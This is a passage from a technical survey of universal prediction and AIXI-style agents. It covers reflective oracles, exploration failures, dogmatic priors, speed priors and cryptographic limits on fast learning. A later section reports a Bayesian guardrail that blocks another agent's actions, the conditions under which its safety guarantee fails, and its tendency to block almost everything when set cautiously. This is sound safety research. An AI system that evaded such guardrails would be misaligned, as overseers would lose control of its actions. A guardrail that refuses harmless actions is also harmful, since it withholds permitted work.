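Levin's larger class of semi-measures does contain the mixture M, but Sterkenburg proves that no program can approximate the learner's forecasts from below. A program can approximate M(x) itself from below by running more and more programs and adding up the weights of those whose output begins with x. But the learner forecasts with the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and a better estimate of the denominator can lower the ratio. If a program could approximate these forecasts from below, another program could print 1s until the estimated probability of a further 1 passed one half, insert a 0, and repeat. The learner would then give a 1 a probability above one half at every inserted 0, which contradicts the fact that its forecasts converge on every computable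 sequence.

He adds that allowing more powerful machines doesn't help, because some version of the argument applies at every level of the standard hierarchy of incomputable problems. He thinks we should conclude that there is no universal prediction method, rather than that Solomonoff's comes close to being one. That seems right if a method has to be something a person could follow. The theorems about M remain true, but they describe a forecaster that is outside the class of forecasters it is compared with.

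### Two learners that predict each other

This omission matters when the source of the data includes a universal learner. An opponent that uses the universal prior to decide its next move is not a computable source, so the hypothesis class of a universal learner facing it doesn't contain the truth. The omission hardly matters for forecasting eclipses, because eclipses don't depend on what universal learners do.

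Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied a general form of this problem in 1993. Two players repeat a game forever. Each has a prior over the strategies the other might be following, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays whatever maximises its expected reward. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player gives positive probability to the strategy the other is following, the players learn to predict each other and eventually play approximately a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone. They called this condition a *grain of truth*. It is a version of realizability, with the added difficulty that the strategy each player is trying to predict depends on what the other believes.

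*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets nothing. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. Whatever the prior, the best reply is another strategy of this kind, so both players have a grain of truth. This can fail if the class also includes tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. A player that has started defecting may then do better to return to cooperation, which none of the original strategies does, so the best reply may lie outside the class.

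Adding the best reply to the hypotheses as well may lead to an endless series of additions, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains. If we add the first player's new strategy to the second player's hypotheses, the second player's forecasts change, and so may its best reply. We then have to add that reply to the first player's hypotheses, which may change the first player's best reply in turn. The players therefore need a class of hypotheses that already contains the best replies of learners who use it. For over twenty years such classes were known only for toy examples like the one above, and several impossibility theorems suggested that larger ones might not exist.

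### Reflective oracles

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein constructed a large class with a grain of truth. They used an *oracle*, which in computability theory is an imaginary device that answers a specified kind of question, even one that no program can answer. A *reflective oracle*, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced in 2015, answers whether the probability that a machine T prints 1 on input x is greater than p. T may consult the same oracle, so some questions are about the oracle's own answers. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less than p. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

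This last permission defeats the diagonal argument. Consider a machine that queries the oracle about whether it will print 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of the answer. Always answering yes would be wrong because the machine would always print 0, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always print 1. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the machine prints 1 with probability exactly one half, in which case a random answer is allowed.

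A machine can find any probability as precisely as it likes by asking the oracle about different values of p and halving the range each time. Two players can therefore predict each other without either having to simulate the other's simulation of it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that the class of strategies computable with a reflective oracle includes every ordinary computable strategy and the best replies of learners whose priors cover the whole class. The oracle also breaks ties by giving a suitably random answer when a player asks which of two moves with the same expected reward is better.

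Suppose a player tries to match an opponent's choice of 0 or 1. The opponent asks the oracle what the player forecasts and does the opposite. If the forecast gives 1 a probability above one half, the opponent is certain to choose 0, so the forecast is off by more than one half. If the opponent's strategy is in the class, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities, so errors that large can happen only finitely often. The forecasts must therefore end up at exactly one half, where the opponent can do no better than toss a coin. Without the oracle, the opponent's strategy is Putnam's construction and works forever.

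No program can answer everything a reflective oracle answers, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that a program can approach the oracle's answers. The program makes a table of rounded answers to the first few questions, then looks for contradictions by running the machines those questions are about for a limited number of steps. If it finds none, it extends the table; otherwise it backtracks. It adds questions, steps and decimal precision as it goes. The answers eventually settle, but nobody can tell when they have.

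Leike and Taylor returned to the problem with Wyeth and Hutter in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They say that the 2016 paper did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. In a known, infinitely repeated game, Bayesian players with priors over the whole class come to play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. This is surprising because equilibrium often requires random moves, while a player who maximises expected reward never has a reason to prefer a random move to the best single one. In this class, the randomness comes from the oracle's answers to ties.

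All the players have to consult the same reflective oracle, and many are possible. Wyeth and colleagues say that equilibrium arises naturally only insofar as it is natural to give the players a common oracle. The construction shows that a rich class can contain its own learners, which the impossibility theorems had put in doubt, but not that two learners who met by chance, each approximating the incomputable in its own way, would have a grain of truth.

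### Learners that are part of their own data

When a learner acts, its record contains its own actions as well as its observations. The standard model of such a learner is AIXI (Hutter, 2000), which uses a universal prior over environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI treats its actions as coming from outside the world, much as a person playing a video game does. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) asked what happens if the universal prior covers the whole record, including the actions. This prior is misspecified because AIXI-like agents are harder to compute than the hypotheses in their class. Little is known about the actions such an agent would produce, so Wyeth and Hutter assumed the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

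Wyeth and Hutter considered a simple world in which the learner chooses a 0 or a 1 and then observes the same symbol. Using an earlier theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, they showed that for some sequences of actions, the universal learner never becomes reliably certain that the observation will repeat the action. Its total loss on the copied symbols grows without limit. These sequences of actions have to be incomputable, but the rule for the observations is very short.

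Since the universal mixture is only a semi-measure, the learner's probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than one. If we divide both by their sum, the forecast for the copied symbol converges to certainty, and Wyeth and Hutter show that the same holds in every computable deterministic world. The learner had been giving the missing probability to the data ending, not to the wrong symbol. Whether anything similar works for worlds that involve chance is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt it. They also don't know whether the agent's own choices would ever produce the troublesome sequences. Their negative result therefore shows that the agent lacks the usual guarantee, but not that it would actually go wrong.

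Meulemans and colleagues study learners that predict their own actions. Each of their hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the learner. Their version of the oracle answers questions about a single forecaster, a universal mixture over all machines that can consult that same oracle. They prove that such a self-referring mixture exists for every suitable prior, and that its forecasts converge to the truth in every universe in its class, including universes with learners that use the mixture.

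A machine may have some probability of never answering. A reflective oracle divides that probability between the symbols 0 and 1, but this oracle does not. The drawbacks are that all learners must share one prior, and that a machine must fix in advance how many questions it will ask before each symbol it prints. The second restriction means that learners can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

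A universal prior over whole universes also favours worlds in which agents resemble each other, because a program that describes two copies of one agent is shorter than a program that describes two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior the learner's own behaviour always carries some information about the rest of the world, an effect that AIXI's prior was designed to avoid. A learner in a prisoner's dilemma may then count its own cooperation as evidence that a similar opponent will cooperate too. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a good reason to cooperate.

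### Hypotheses that need to be only partly right

Reflective oracles enlarge the class of hypotheses to include the learner. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, instead allows incomplete hypotheses. An ordinary hypothesis assigns a single probability to each sequence of observations, so it is false if it gets any part of the world wrong. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and is true if the real distribution is in the set, so it can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open.

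If the odd positions of a sequence hold the digits of Omega and each even position repeats the symbol before it, every computable hypothesis about the whole sequence is false. But the hypothesis "every second symbol repeats the one before it" describes a set of distributions, one for each way the odd positions might behave, and this set contains the truth. A learner with this hypothesis can safely bet everything on the repeated symbols, because every distribution in the set makes the same prediction for them.

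The set contains every possibility for the odd positions, so the learner needs a rule for choosing when the distributions disagree. In infra-Bayesianism, it picks the action with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set. Suppose 90% of the odd symbols are 1s, and the learner is offered a bet on each one that wins one unit on a 1 and loses one unit on a 0. Accepting would gain 0.8 units per bet on average. But the set contains a distribution under which every odd symbol is 0, so the worst expected result of accepting is a loss of one unit, and the learner declines every time.

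A more specific hypothesis would help. If the learner came to rely on the hypothesis that at least 70% of the odd symbols are 1, the worst expected result of accepting the bet would be a gain of 0.4, so it would accept. The class still has to contain a set of distributions that includes the truth and is narrow enough to be useful. The set of all distributions always includes the truth, but a learner with only this hypothesis would never accept a bet it could lose. Pessimism therefore protects the learner from the parts of the world it can't describe, but also makes it miss every opportunity those parts offer.

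The universal prior may already contain something similar. Sterkenburg cites several attempts to interpret the shortfall in a semi-measure, including one by Wyeth and Hutter. He is sceptical of reading it as the chance that the universe ends, because one could record that event in the data like any other. The shortfall could also represent ignorance. If a semi-measure gives 0 a probability of 0.5 and 1 a probability of 0.3, the missing 0.2 might belong to either symbol, so the probability of a 1 is anything from 0.3 to 0.5. A reflective oracle picks one value from this range, whereas an infra-Bayesian learner keeps the whole range and plans for the worst case. On this reading, the universal learner in the copying world was never wrong about the copied symbol, because the top of its range approaches certainty and only the bottom stays short of it.

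## Why a guarantee about prediction does not protect an agent that acts

A learner that only makes forecasts receives the same data whatever it believes. An agent's actions affect which data it receives, so a false belief can keep it from ever seeing the evidence against that belief. This can happen even when the truth is in the hypothesis class, as with AIXI.

### What AIXI learns

At each step, AIXI acts, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule that picks the next action given the record so far. AIXI's mixture, ξ, is a weighted average like the universal learner's, except that each hypothesis gives probabilities to the observations and rewards that would follow any sequence of actions.

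The *value* of a policy is its expected total future reward. Each step counts γ times as much as the step before, where γ is a number below 1, and the total is rescaled so that a reward of 1 forever has a value of 1. AIXI always follows the policy with the highest value under ξ. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), this is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments with the prior's weights, though another agent may do better in any particular environment.

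The regret bound still holds for AIXI's predictions of its actions' consequences. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites the resulting theorem that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. But AIXI observes only the consequences of actions it takes. If two hypotheses differ only about an action it never takes, they assign the same probability to everything it observes, so the odds between them never change.

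### An action the agent never tries

Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, and the agent has never tried the only other action. The agent considers two hypotheses about what would happen if it took the untried action even once. It assigns probability 0.1 to receiving a reward of 1 forever and probability 0.9 to receiving a reward of 0 forever. The familiar action therefore has a value of 0.5 and the untried one a value of 0.1. The agent takes the familiar action and receives 0.5, as both hypotheses predicted, so its beliefs stay the same. It repeats this calculation at every step and never tries the other action.

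If the untried action would pay 1 forever, the agent permanently gives up half the available reward, even though the true hypothesis was in its class with a prior probability of 0.1. That prior limits the agent's regret as a forecaster to 3.3 bits, and its forecasting loss is zero because it predicts every reward correctly. Enough tosses could overcome even a tiny prior for the fair coin, but more data won't help here because none of it shows what the untried action would pay.

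The example depends on the bad outcome being permanent. If the agent could return to the familiar action after one reward of 0, trying the other action once would have a value of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5γ. This is more than the familiar action's 0.5 if γ is above 0.89, so a patient agent would try it.

Even when mistakes are reversible, an agent may stop exploring too early. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe an agent with γ = 0.9 and one action that always gives a reward of 0.5. With a prior probability of one half, a second action gives 0 forever. Otherwise, it gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. Trying the second action at the start is worthwhile, with a value of at least 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls below 1%.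 Another attempt then has a value of at most about 0.46, which is less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent never tries again, even if the second action starts giving 1 at step 150.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter show that a universal prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy. Choose a computable policy π, such as always doing nothing, and a small number ε. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from π. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell". The new mixture is

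ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ.

The prior ξ′ still gives every computable environment a positive weight, so it is as universal as ξ. Leike and Hutter prove that the next action of the policy π is the only optimal one under ξ′ if the agent has followed π so far and the value of π under ξ is still above ε.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes, so their posterior probabilities stay at 1/(1+ε) and ε/(1+ε) respectively. Continuing with π has a value above ε under both. Departing from π has a value of 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value under the posterior is at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore keeps following π. With ε = 1/9, the posterior probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, as in the example above. Any reward after a departure would refute ν, but the agent never departs.

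Replacing ξ with ξ′ hardly matters for forecasting. With ε = 0.01, every environment keeps at least 1/200 of its old weight, which raises the limit on total log loss by at most 7.6 bits. But the same change can determine every action an agent takes. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and π gets every third bit right and the others wrong. An AIXI that is dogmatic about π then does worse than random guessing, even though it could learn to forecast the rewards for its own guesses perfectly.

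The choice of machine therefore matters much more for acting than for forecasting. The machine with the billion 0s needed a very long program to imitate an ordinary one. A machine that yields the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 needs only about 7 extra bits to do so, and if π is simple, an ordinary machine can imitate it with a short program too. Requiring short interpreters therefore does not exclude the dogmatic machine. Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, but they point out that a limit on interpreter length moves the problem to the choice of a reference machine.

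They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. The measure they examine scores a policy by its expected reward under a universal prior, so AIXI gets the highest score if the same machine defines both the agent and the test. If the machines differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and for some machines, a policy that does nothing scores close to the maximum. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the dogmatic prior to classes that do not contain the mixture ξ, by giving each environment a heavily weighted copy that punishes departures from π.

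The theorem shows that universality alone cannot rule out such bad behaviour. It does not show that AIXI on a familiar machine would behave this badly, since nobody would choose a dogmatic prior on purpose. But even a better machine would not guarantee that AIXI behaves well in every computable environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that for any deterministic policy, including AIXI's, there is an environment where the policy's value never settles within 1/4 of the best achievable value. Leike and Hutter mention one important exception to their own negative results. Bayesian planning does converge to the best behaviour if the class contains only environments with a finite number of fully visible states, the agent can always get back to any state, and the agent becomes ever more far-sighted.

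### Exploring on purpose

One remedy is to make the agent try actions that its current beliefs count against. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this:

- An *optimistic* agent plans with whichever hypothesis in a chosen set promises the most reward. In the example, it takes the untried action immediately.
- *Thompson sampling* draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. In the example, each draw has a 10% chance of picking the favourable hypothesis, so after 44 draws the agent has tried the action with a probability of over 99%.
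- A *knowledge-seeking* agent chooses actions that it expects to change its beliefs. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe BayesExp, which behaves like AIXI except for bursts of knowledge-seeking whenever the expected gain in information exceeds a threshold that slowly falls to zero. Trying the action in the example would yield an expected 0.47 bits of information, so its turn eventually comes.

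These methods restore a guarantee. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap between the value of Thompson sampling and the best achievable value shrinks to zero. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, forecasts its own future rewards directly instead of modelling the environment, and takes a random action with a small fixed probability at every step. It eventually gets within any chosen margin of the best achievable value, provided its hypotheses about its own rewards include the true one. This is again a grain-of-truth condition, which Kim and Lee satisfy with a reflective oracle.

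All these guarantees compare the agent with the best it can still do from its current position. If the untried action leads to a reward of 0 forever, Thompson sampling will eventually take it. From then on every policy has a value of 0, so the agent counts as optimal.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond this example. They assume that the true environment offers no way to approach the maximum reward forever. An agent guaranteed to converge to the best achievable value in every computable environment must then keep trying everything. If it stopped trying something, it would be ignoring the computable hypothesis that one more attempt brings the maximum reward forever. So every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. Cohen and colleagues say this result makes AIXI's tendency to stop exploring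 look reasonable.

A better learning rule won't solve this on its own. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with nothing to show which is which. Any agent does badly in one of the two possible worlds. To avoid this, the agent needs outside information or an assumption that rules out one of the worlds.

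### Caution across several hypotheses

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that combines caution with help from a mentor. The agent keeps its most probable hypotheses, adding them in order until their total posterior probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case value over those hypotheses. It sometimes lets the mentor choose the action, especially when it thinks the mentor might get much more reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero.

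The table shows the eventual reward per step in the example.

| Agent | If the untried action leads to 1 forever | If it leads to 0 forever |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 1 | 0 |
| Pessimist with a mentor who knows the right action | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pessimist with a mentor who never tries the action | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For each such event E within a chosen limit of computational complexity, the class contains a hypothesis that agrees with the truth until E happens and predicts zero reward afterwards. It works just like the hell in the dogmatic prior, but here it protects the agent. While E has not happened, this hypothesis keeps a fixed ratio c to the probability of the truth. If the agent keeps it among the hypotheses it considers, it will not cause E. The probability that the agent never causes E for the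 first time on its own is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true environment. Suppose the truth has a weight of 2^(−20) and c is 2^(−10). For this formula to guarantee 99% safety, the hypotheses the agent ignores may hold at most about one part in 100 billion of the posterior.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone at first, and that the posterior from this period could serve as the new prior. The truth may have a much larger weight in this posterior, because the mentor's experience lowers the weight of hypotheses it contradicts. But the truth must still share its probability with every hypothesis that differs from it only about the effects of actions the mentor never takes.

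Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply the same idea to a guardrail that blocks another agent's actions. The guardrail goes down the list of hypotheses from the most probable. It keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all those above it. It blocks an action if any hypothesis it has kept gives too high a probability of harm. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the truth never falls below δ times its prior. So if

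α < δ · (prior probability of the truth),

then with at least that probability the guardrail always keeps the truth and never underestimates the risk. For a truth with a weight of 2^(−20) and δ = 0.01, α must be below about one in 100 million.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an agent choosing among ten options, in a game that ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. There were 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the rewards, so a guarantee with δ = 0.05 requires α to be below about 1 in 20,000. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, and the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it blocked little and the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as averaging the risk over the posterior. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem, since some simple hypotheses may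 wrongly predict harm from a harmless action however much data there is.

Both schemes fail if the truth has no weight, and they become extremely cautious if its weight is small. The universal prior gives every computable truth some weight, but choosing β or α safely requires a lower limit on that weight. Bengio and colleagues prove a version that needs only a positive weight. However, it holds only after an unknown amount of data, and it assumes that the data are independent and come from a fixed source. An agent that changes its behaviour as it learns does not produce such data.

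Plaut and colleagues avoid prior weights by assuming that similar situations call for similar actions. Their agent asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Even when some errors are irreversible, the agent's average shortfall in reward compared with the mentor falls to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. But learning slows sharply as the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation grows. With ten dimensions, halving the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing in unfamiliar situations. The guarantee for this agent requires that situations arise independently from a fixed source and that doing nothing is safe, and learning still slows sharply as the number of dimensions grows.

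## Why the universal prior cannot be computed, and what time limits cost

A problem is *incomputable* if no algorithm gives the answer, and *intractable* if an algorithm exists but takes too long. Putnam's diagonal argument shows that the universal learner's forecasts are incomputable, so no future computer will produce them. Limiting the length and running time of the programs makes the forecasts computable, but they are often still intractable.

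### Forecasts that settle at an unknown time

A computer can still approach M(x) and M(x1) from below by running ever more programs, but the forecast of a 1 is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), which can fall as well as rise. Suppose the estimates are 0.0010 for M(x1) and 0.0011 for M(x), so the forecast of a 1 is 91%. Then a slow 9-bit program, with a weight of about 0.0020, finishes printing x and goes on to print a 0. The forecast drops to 33%, and another slow program may push it up again. The changes eventually shrink toward zero because the weights have a finite sum, but the computer can't determine how far the current forecast is from its final value. It could bound the error by adding up the weights of all programs that might still affect the forecast, but some of these will run forever without printing anything more, so the bound never shrinks to zero.

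A quantity is *limit computable* if a program can produce a series of estimates that converges to it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare such a program to an algorithm that one can stop at any time for a preliminary answer. The answer will be close if the program has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. They consider limit computability the least one should require of an ideal learner, because an ordinary computer can't even approach anything harder. Some versions of the universal prior fail this requirement:

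| Version of the universal prior | Probability of a sequence | Forecast of the next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| M | a program can approach it from below | limit computable |
| M, rescaled so that forecasts add up to one | limit computable | limit computable |
| M without the programs that stop printing | not limit computable on some machines | not limit computable on some machines |

The last row gives another reason to keep the hypotheses under which the data may end. Without them, a computer may be unable even to approach the forecasts.

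Anyone who uses the forecasts has to stop the computer at some point, and Sterkenburg points out that this creates a dilemma. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is an ordinary computable forecaster, so it is no longer universal. If no program can make the decision, it is hard to argue that the forecasts can be used in practice.

### Running every short program

The simplest way to get a forecast in finite time is to consider only programs of up to l bits and run each for at most t steps. The learner drops the programs that don't finish. Each remaining program gives a probability that the next symbol is 1, and the learner averages these probabilities, weighting each program by its length and past success as before.

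Since no program is the beginning of another, at most 2⁴⁰ programs, or about 1.1 trillion, have 40 bits or fewer. With l = 40 and t = 1,000,000, one forecast therefore takes about 10¹⁸ steps, or 35 years on a processor that performs a billion steps per second. Forty bits is only five characters of ordinary text. Raising the limit to 60 bits would increase the time to about 36 million years.

The regret bound still holds for every hypothesis within these limits. Hypotheses that need more than 40 bits or more than the permitted time have zero weight, so misspecification is possible again. Putnam's construction produces one such hypothesis, a sequence that always contradicts the learner's prediction. Its program is short, but it has to run the learner to find each symbol. This takes about 10¹⁸ steps, and the learner covers only hypotheses that need at most a million.

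### Levin search

Levin devised a search that does not require choosing l and t in advance. It proceeds in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of up to i bits, giving a program of ℓ bits 2^(i−ℓ) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 10-bit program gets one step and a 5-bit program gets 32. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, calculate that the first k phases take

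2^(k+1) · (k − 1) + 2

steps in total. A program of ℓ bits that needs T steps finishes in the first phase whose number is at least ℓ + log₂ T.

Suppose a 20-bit program prints the record in a million steps. Levin search finishes in phase 40, after at most about 8.6 × 10¹³ steps, which take a day on the processor that needed 35 years to run every program of up to 40 bits. If the program has 40 bits, the search finishes in phase 60, after about 4,300 years. Levin search is therefore much faster than running every program if the right program is short, but slower if it is long. Adding a bit to the program or doubling its running time slightly more than doubles the search time.

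### Priors that penalise slow programs

Levin search finds a single program, while a Bayesian learner needs a weight for every program. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a *speed prior* in 2002, which gives less weight to slower programs. Filan and colleagues studied it along with a variant of their own:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x),

where the sum runs over the programs p that print x, ℓ(p) is the length of p, and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes. Doubling a program's running time lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length.

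If a program of ℓ bits prints the record in t steps, the learner's total log loss is therefore at most ℓ + log₂ t bits. The table gives this limit for a 20-bit program at different speeds. With the universal prior, the limit would be 20 bits at every speed.

| Steps needed to print n symbols | Limit on loss after 1,000 symbols (bits) | Limit on loss after 1,000,000 symbols (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 40 | 60 |
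| n³ | 50 | 80 |
| 2ⁿ | 1,020 | 1,000,020 |

The first two programs run in *polynomial time*, meaning that their number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The learner's loss on such sequences is only slightly higher under the speed prior. For the third program, the limit on the loss is no better than the loss from treating every symbol as a coin toss. If no faster program prints the sequence, a better proof would not help. Filan and colleagues show that all sequences that take more than t steps to print share a prior probability of at most 1/t, so the learner loses at least log₂ t bits on such a sequence. The speed prior gives every computable sequence some weight, but the weight of the slow ones shrinks too fast for the learner to benefit.

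Schmidhuber's original prior gives a program of length ℓ that runs for t steps a weight of about 2^(−2ℓ)/t, so it penalises length twice. This hardly matters for a fixed sequence with a short program. But if the source involves chance, the programs that print the data must contain the random outcomes, and the prior penalises their length twice too. Filan and colleagues suspect that their result for sources that involve chance does not hold for Schmidhuber's prior.

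| | Schmidhuber's prior | Variant by Filan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What it provably learns | fixed sequences that a program prints in polynomial time | these, and sources with chance whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time |
| Time to compute it, at worst | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Time on a sequence that a program prints in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |

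The times in the table are upper limits. *Exponential* means growth like 2ⁿ, and *doubly exponential* means growth like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which has 309 digits when n is 10. On fixed sequences from polynomial-time programs, each learner's number of errors grows at most in proportion to log n. On sources that involve chance, the variant's expected loss is at most 2D + 2√(L·D) higher than that of a forecaster who knows the source. Here L is that forecaster's expected loss, and D grows like log n.

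Filan and colleagues also prove that no program can compute either prior in polynomial time, even approximately. If one could, a polynomial-time program could also generate the sequence that always contradicts the learner's forecasts. The learner would have to learn this sequence while getting every symbol wrong, which is impossible. Like the universal prior, a speed prior is harder to compute than the hypotheses a learner can learn well with it.

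Fixing limits on program length and running time in advance gives a polynomial-time learner. Filan and colleagues describe a 1989 method by Vladimir Vovk that covers sources whose first n symbols need only about log n bits of program and a fixed polynomial number of steps. There are only about n programs of log₂ n bits, so the learner can try them all in polynomial time. But it would not reach 128-bit programs until it had seen about 2¹²⁸ symbols. A universal learner that is fast in practice would have to find long programs without trying them all.

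### The barrier from cryptography

Cryptographers rely on this being impossible in general. A *pseudorandom generator* is a fast program that stretches a short random string, the *seed*, into a much longer sequence. It is secure if no fast test can distinguish its output from coin tosses.

Suppose a generator with a 1,000-bit program and a 128-bit seed prints a million bits. The hypothesis "this generator with a random seed" gives the output a probability of at least 2^(−128) and has a weight of 2^(−1000) in the universal prior. The ideal learner's total loss is therefore at most 1,128 bits. It would do this by comparing the million bits with the output of every seed. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ seeds, so even at 10¹⁸ per second this would take about 11 trillion years.

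A fast learner loses nearly a million bits on the generator's output. On n fair coin tosses, the probability that a forecaster's total loss is at least k bits below n is at most 2^(−k), because the probabilities it gives to all possible sequences cannot add up to more than one. If a fast learner often saved 20 bits on the generator's output, we could use its loss as a fast test for that output, and the test would mistake real coin tosses for the generator's output less than once in a million times. A secure generator passes every fast test, so the learner can't often save even 20 bits. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026), a survey of this field, uses the same kind of argument to turn a successful learner into an attack on cryptography.

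The generator and the right seed together make a 1,128-bit program that prints the sequence quickly and has no loss. The fast learner's regret against this program is nearly a million bits, because finding the true hypothesis takes too long, even though running it takes almost no time. So no fast learner can match the universal learner's regret bound, even if its only competitors are fast programs of about a thousand bits.

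Telling the learner which generator to expect does not help. Suppose the learner considers only two hypotheses, each with a prior of one half: a fair coin, and this generator with a random seed. The truth is one of the two, so exact Bayesian updating would limit the total loss to 129 bits. But to apply Bayes' rule, the learner must know whether any seed could have produced the record, and no fast program can reliably determine that.

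### Extrapolation and one-way functions

Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. Goldberg and colleagues note that they exist if and only if *one-way functions* do. A fast program can calculate a one-way function, but no fast program can invert it except on a tiny fraction of inputs. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a standard candidate, since nobody has published a fast way to recover the primes from their product on an ordinary computer.

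Russell Impagliazzo and Levin proved in 1990 that efficient *universal extrapolation* is possible if and only if one-way functions do not exist. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) gives a formal statement. Take any fast program that turns random bits r into an output. An extrapolator looks at the output and produces random bits r′ that could have led to it. It succeeds if the pair of r′ and the output has almost the same distribution as the pair of r and the output. (The formal version requires this only for infinitely many input lengths.)

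To forecast, one applies this to the part of a sequence printed so far to get r′, then runs the program with r′. The program's next output is a random draw from approximately the right forecast. But finding r′ means inverting the program, which a one-way function prevents.

*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) connects the difficulty of universal extrapolation to program length. Universal extrapolation is infeasible if and only if every fast program fails on a noticeable share of random strings when it tries to calculate the length of the shortest program that prints the string within a polynomial time limit. The universal prior favours sequences with short programs, and this equivalence shows that recognising such sequences under a time limit is about as hard as breaking cryptography.

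Even if one-way functions do not exist, the known extrapolation method could be slow. Goldberg and colleagues explain that its running time can grow exponentially with the *computational depth* of the record, which is roughly how many bits longer the shortest fast program for the record is than the shortest program of any speed. For a source with an s-bit program, the depth can be proportional to s, so the method may be little faster than trying all the programs.

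Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima removed this obstacle in 2026, under the assumption that a fast program can distinguish strings that have a short, fast program from strings that have no short program at all. They divide the record into blocks. When the learner extrapolates the current block, it treats the earlier blocks as extra input that programs can use without adding to their length. The total depth is at most about s, so with enough blocks, most have little depth of their own. Extrapolating those blocks is fast.

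The resulting learner runs in time polynomial in s as well as in its other parameters. According to the proofs, it needs more data than the ideal learner. Halving the error allowed in each forecast multiplies the number of observations known to be enough by about 64, compared with 4 for the ideal learner. But the assumption contradicts the existence of one-way functions, so the result applies only if secure cryptography is impossible.

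If one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, then a fast learner must sometimes treat a lawful source as noise. For example, it cannot always tell a pseudorandom generator from a fair coin. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) notes that this barrier remains even if the learner gets a polynomial number of observations and may make errors of a constant size, and proves a similar result for learning sequences of quantum states.

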